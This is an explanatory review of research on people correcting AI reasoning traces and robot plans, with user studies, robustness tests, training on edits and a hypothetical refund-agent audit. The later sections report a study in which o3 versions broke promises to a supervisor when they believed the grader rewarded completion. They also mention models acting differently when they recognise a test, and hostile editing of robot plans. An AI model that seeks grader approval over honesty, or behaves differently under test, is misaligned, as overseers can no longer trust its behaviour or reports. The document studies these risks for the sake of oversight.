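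Sixteen people tried Hippo and a simpler version in which they edited the trace as plain text. They asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who resist help. On average, they rated their control at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text. With Hippo they also felt more confident about their decisions, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the responses. Dilemmas like these have no agreed answer, so the study couldn't show whether Hippo led to better decisions.

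Seven participants read Hippo's response more cautiously than the other version's, and seven read it less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants explained, "I trust the final response to align with my feedback." Hippo supports this trust by highlighting the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the response. But another language model finds these matches by checking whether the sentence follows from the reasoning. A sentence can follow from an edit that had no influence on it, so the highlighting is poor evidence that the edit changed the response.

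*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) measured whether people's feedback led to right answers. The system writes its reasoning in separate steps, each containing everything needed to check it. When a user comments on the faulty step, the model keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest. Eighty people each checked four solutions to mathematics problems, two of them wrong, and saw either this format or ordinary reasoning.

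| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong solutions put right, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the new, self-contained format significantly easier and more useful. On average, they were worse at judging solutions and getting them corrected, but not significantly so. Schröppel suggests that the format's length may have cancelled out its benefit, since it was about three times as long.

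*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result. Its system draws the model's reasoning as a graph. Users can flag a step as wrong, delete it and everything that depends on it, or add their own step for the model to continue from. In a study with 24 students, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 91.7 per cent with the graph and 74.8 per cent with a trace that users could only accept or regenerate. Trust rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

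Some of this gain probably comes from the students' own knowledge. Anyone who can do school mathematics can graft the right step onto the graph, and the comparison group had no way to contribute what they knew. In one of the paper's examples, the model counts the legs of a farmer's cows and chickens, reaches the right total of 98, and then adds two for the farmer. The user only prunes the last two steps. This corrects the answer, but the model has done nothing differently and would presumably make the same mistake if given the problem again.

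Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, come closest to measuring uptake, meaning whether the model acts on a correction. The user edits the model's answer like a document with tracked changes, and the system prepares a new prompt from it:

1. It shortens the text before the edit and hides the numbers in it.
2. It puts the edited words in bold.
3. It removes what came after the edit, apart from any headings.
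4. A second language model condenses the result, and the first model answers the question again.

The researchers hide and remove so much because a model that sees its old answer with one step changed tends to reproduce the old ending. Without this processing, the correction rate fell by about 23 per cent. But the processing also means that the model never receives exactly what the user wrote, and the second model could change the user's meaning.

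The correction rate is the share of attempts in which the model got the targeted step right. The table compares editing with pointing out the error in conversation.

| Model | Conversation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 | 71% | 83% |

Editing worked better for all three models, but between a tenth and a fifth of the corrections still failed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The corrections were also unusually good, because most came from a program that had access to the right solutions.

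### Could a model override a valid correction?

A model that continues from an edited trace may also contradict the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and Wikipedia passages into the traces of nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then let each model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, and the larger ones recovered more reliably. The strongest stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

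Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. In one problem, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, and the model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." This is reassuring when the inserted text is a mistake, but it would be a problem if the model rejected a user's valid correction in the same way.

The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because it used only problems that all the models had already solved, whereas users make corrections when the model is wrong. One intervention inserted a correct step written by another model. In the paper's example, the model again began with "Wait", then worked out that the step was right and used it. This suggests that the model doubts unfamiliar text whether it is true or false, and that what it does next depends on whether it can check the text.

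An agent can often check a correction to its mathematics by calculation. It can't check a shop policy that way, such as when the manager inserts "we do not hold a customer's writing against them" into the refund agent's reasoning. The agent might accept the policy or find some other reason to refuse. Hao and colleagues changed models' lists by planting reasons in their traces, which suggests that models often act on inserted reasons they can't verify.

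A model is also unlikely to give the manager's words special weight, because it can hardly tell that anyone inserted them. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether someone had altered their traces. The models did no better than guessing without a warning that this was possible, and only slightly better with one. They were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own. A manager who wants to change a policy should therefore state the new policy as an instruction, which the agent can at least distinguish from its own reasoning.

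Edits can also have side effects. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning trace without changing its content, most expressions of doubt disappeared. The original model then continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes than after most other edits. A user who rewords the reasoning while correcting one step might make the model less likely to catch its remaining errors.

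### Robots with written plans

Robots provide a clearer test, because researchers can compare the edited text with a physical action. A vision-language-action policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these policies first write a short plan, which their designers say a person can read and correct.

An early example is the robot in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting that robot's plan once per attempt, based on a person's feedback, raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

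Trinh and colleagues ran a stricter test on another policy, DeepThinkVLA, in a simulated kitchen scene with ten tasks. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the plan or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

| Instruction | Plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
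| Names swapped | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

A correct plan recovered more than half of the success lost to the wrong instruction, and success improved in all ten tasks. The plan therefore guides this robot. But the researchers had predicted that a correct plan would bring success to within 15 points of normal, and it fell 38 points short. Either the wrong instruction still strongly influenced the robot, or the conflict between the two texts itself reduced success.

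Other tests of the same policy make the plan look less important. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 92.7 per cent of attempts with an empty plan and 93.0 per cent with its own. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reversed particular claims in the plan, such as by changing "grasp" to "release". The robot's success rate did not change significantly, and its movements changed, but not in the direction the edits called for.

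These results are compatible if the plan matters mainly for choosing the object. A correct instruction already identifies the object, so the robot can do without a plan, but a false name in the plan can still lead it to the wrong object. Its hand movements may depend mostly on the camera image, which would explain why "release" didn't make it let go. If so, a person could redirect this robot by changing the object named in the plan but not by changing the action, and couldn't tell from the plan which edit would work.

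Whether a correction changes the action also depends on the network's design. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning strongly influences the decision when the network generates the action from it. *TacitVLA* (2026) compares this design with one whose action module has no access to the reasoning, and finds that both perform equally well. Learning to write the reasoning had improved the part of the network that the reasoning and action modules share. When the action module lacks access to the reasoning, a written plan might be accurate and sensible, but editing it could not change the robot's movement.

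Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, propose a standard for self-driving cars that would rule this out. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right, and the camera image should not be able to restore the original decision by a separate route. They consider it impractical to train for this directly, so they reward plans that are consistent with the scene and the action. They acknowledge that a car could pass every consistency check and still choose its path by some other means.

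### From one run to the next

Editing a trace or plan affects only that run. The same model handles the next customer's request, with no record of what the manager changed. A standing instruction is the simplest way to make a correction last because it is included with every request, although the agent may not always follow it.

The alternative is to train the model on the correction. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes doing this with small edits to reasoning traces. A program or another language model acts as editor and finds the first place where the trace breaks an instruction, such as to reason in Chinese. The editor replaces a few words there and lets the model continue, repeating this if the model breaks the instruction again. Training then uses only the replaced words. The rest of the trace is the model's own, so the training concentrates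 on mistakes the model actually makes.

This could improve an agent's explanations without improving its decisions. Suppose the refund agent's trace contains "the message is careless, so the claim is doubtful", and the manager changes it to "the purchase was 45 days old". Training on the edit reduces this loss:

> loss = −(average log probability of the replacement words)

If the agent comes to give each replacement word a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The loss does not include the decision, so it is the same whether an agent that writes the new words stops penalising customers for their English or still refuses exactly the same people. Better words may lead to better decisions if the decision depends on the trace. But if the decision depends directly on the customer's message, training has only removed the manager's best clue to the fault. The penalties on explanations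 that Ross and colleagues introduced carry a similar risk.

Evidence from driving shows that behaviour can also improve without better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after training that rewarded it for following a good path. After training, the model often drove a better path even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

Training on corrections also teaches an agent what the person correcting it approves of. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly such knowledge can drive a model's behaviour. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards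 finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents saying the reverse. They then gave the models coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
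|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mostly when it believed honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour in such a model may change only its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. By the same reasoning, the refund agent might learn that the manager dislikes explanations that mention English. Its decisions might then improve where it expects the manager to look and stay the same elsewhere.

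The experiment did not involve corrections to explanations, and the researchers implanted the beliefs deliberately. It shows that a model can come to depend this much on its grader's preferences, and that more of the usual training can increase the dependence. It doesn't show how common the problem is in released agents.

### Mistaken users, hostile users and actions that last

The rule that a system should always honour feedback did little harm in EluciDebug, because a mistaken user only misfiled some messages and could undo the change. The rule is riskier for an agent that acts for a shop or moves a robot's arm, where a mistaken correction may do more harm or be harder to undo.

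The most ordinary difficulty is that well-meaning users make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong correction faithfully and then rationalise the result, and Pather and colleagues note that users may steer the model towards an answer they already had in mind. Because an effective edit changes what the agent does, a wrong edit can do harm. In the robot kitchen, correct text raised success by 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong, and wrong text lowered it by 20.8 points when the instruction was right. A car that met the strict standard for plans would turn right when someone typed "turn right", even if turning was unsafe.

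An agent that resists doubtful corrections will also block some valid ones, and if it does so silently, the manager will believe the fault is fixed. Pather and colleagues suggest that a model could prompt users to justify a change that strongly contradicts it. Justifying a valid change takes a minute or two, and the prompt gives users who are wrong a chance to reconsider. It also keeps users from feeling ignored, even if the system hasn't applied their feedback yet.

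The agent should not act on feedback from hostile users. Trinh and colleagues point out that someone who can rewrite a robot's plan before it acts needs no access to the robot or its camera, and that safeguards that screen instructions don't check the plan. The models that Napa and colleagues tested would be unlikely to notice the tampering. Protection has to come from outside the model, by limiting who can edit the text and recording each change. At the shop, a second person could approve any correction that affects more than one request, which would also catch some honest mistakes.

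The principle of reversibility is hard to apply fully because undoing a correction does not undo its effects. The manager can delete a standing instruction in a moment. If the company has retrained the agent, it can return to a saved copy of the old model, but it then loses every correction made since. Neither step recovers money from customers who should not have received it, or brings back a customer who gave up after an unfair refusal.

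Some physical actions are easier to reverse. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot whose user can interrupt with "the milk, not the butter". A second AI system rewrites the instruction, and the robot retraces its movement before starting again, because a half-finished task leaves it in positions that its training didn't cover. Retracing works if the robot has only reached for the butter, but not if it has already knocked over the milk. When an action can't be undone this way, the agent should wait for approval before acting, or the user should try the correction on past cases before it affects new ones.

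### Checking a correction with matched requests

The manager of the refund agent can run such a trial without relying on any explanation. In a hypothetical example, the manager takes 100 past requests in non-standard English and has someone rewrite each one in standard English, keeping the purchase, the date and the complaint the same. A second person checks that the rewrites add no facts. The agent then decides all 200 requests, but no refunds are paid.

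The agent rejects 30 of the original requests and 10 of the rewritten ones. The manager, who has read only the agent's explanations, relaxes the rule about dates and runs the same requests again.

| | Rejected in non-standard English | Rejected in standard English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20 points |
| After the correction | 22 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 points |

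The correction has worked by most measures, but it has missed the fault. The agent adopted it, and total rejections fell from 40 to 24. They fell equally for both groups of customers, however, so the gap between the groups is unchanged. The relative disparity has grown, with requests in non-standard English now eleven times as likely to be rejected as those in standard English, up from three times before the change.

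The gap is too large to be chance. Suppose that whenever the agent rejected a request in standard English, it also rejected the original, non-standard version. Then the outcomes differed in 20 pairs, and in all 20 the agent rejected only the non-standard version. If the wording made no difference and these outcomes were random, the probability of that would be about one in a million. If the gap were smaller, ruling out chance would require more pairs or several runs of each request.

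The manager can now instruct the agent to disregard how customers write. A third run should bring the first column down to about 2. Closing the gap is not enough to show that the correction worked, because the gap would also close if the agent began rejecting 22 requests in each group, or approving everything, including claims with no receipt. The manager should therefore decide in advance which of the 100 purchases deserve a refund, and add some requests that the agent should refuse.

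The manager should also hold back some pairs for a final test, to guard against overfitting. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the requests should look like ordinary work. The company should repeat the check with new requests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because a correction that worked in one version may not work in the next.

Comparing matched requests can still miss a related fault. The rewritten messages keep the customer's name, so if the agent stopped reacting to grammar and started reacting to foreign names, it would treat both versions of each request equally badly and the gap would be zero. To detect this, the manager would have to vary the names as well, or compare how real customers from different groups fare after the correction.
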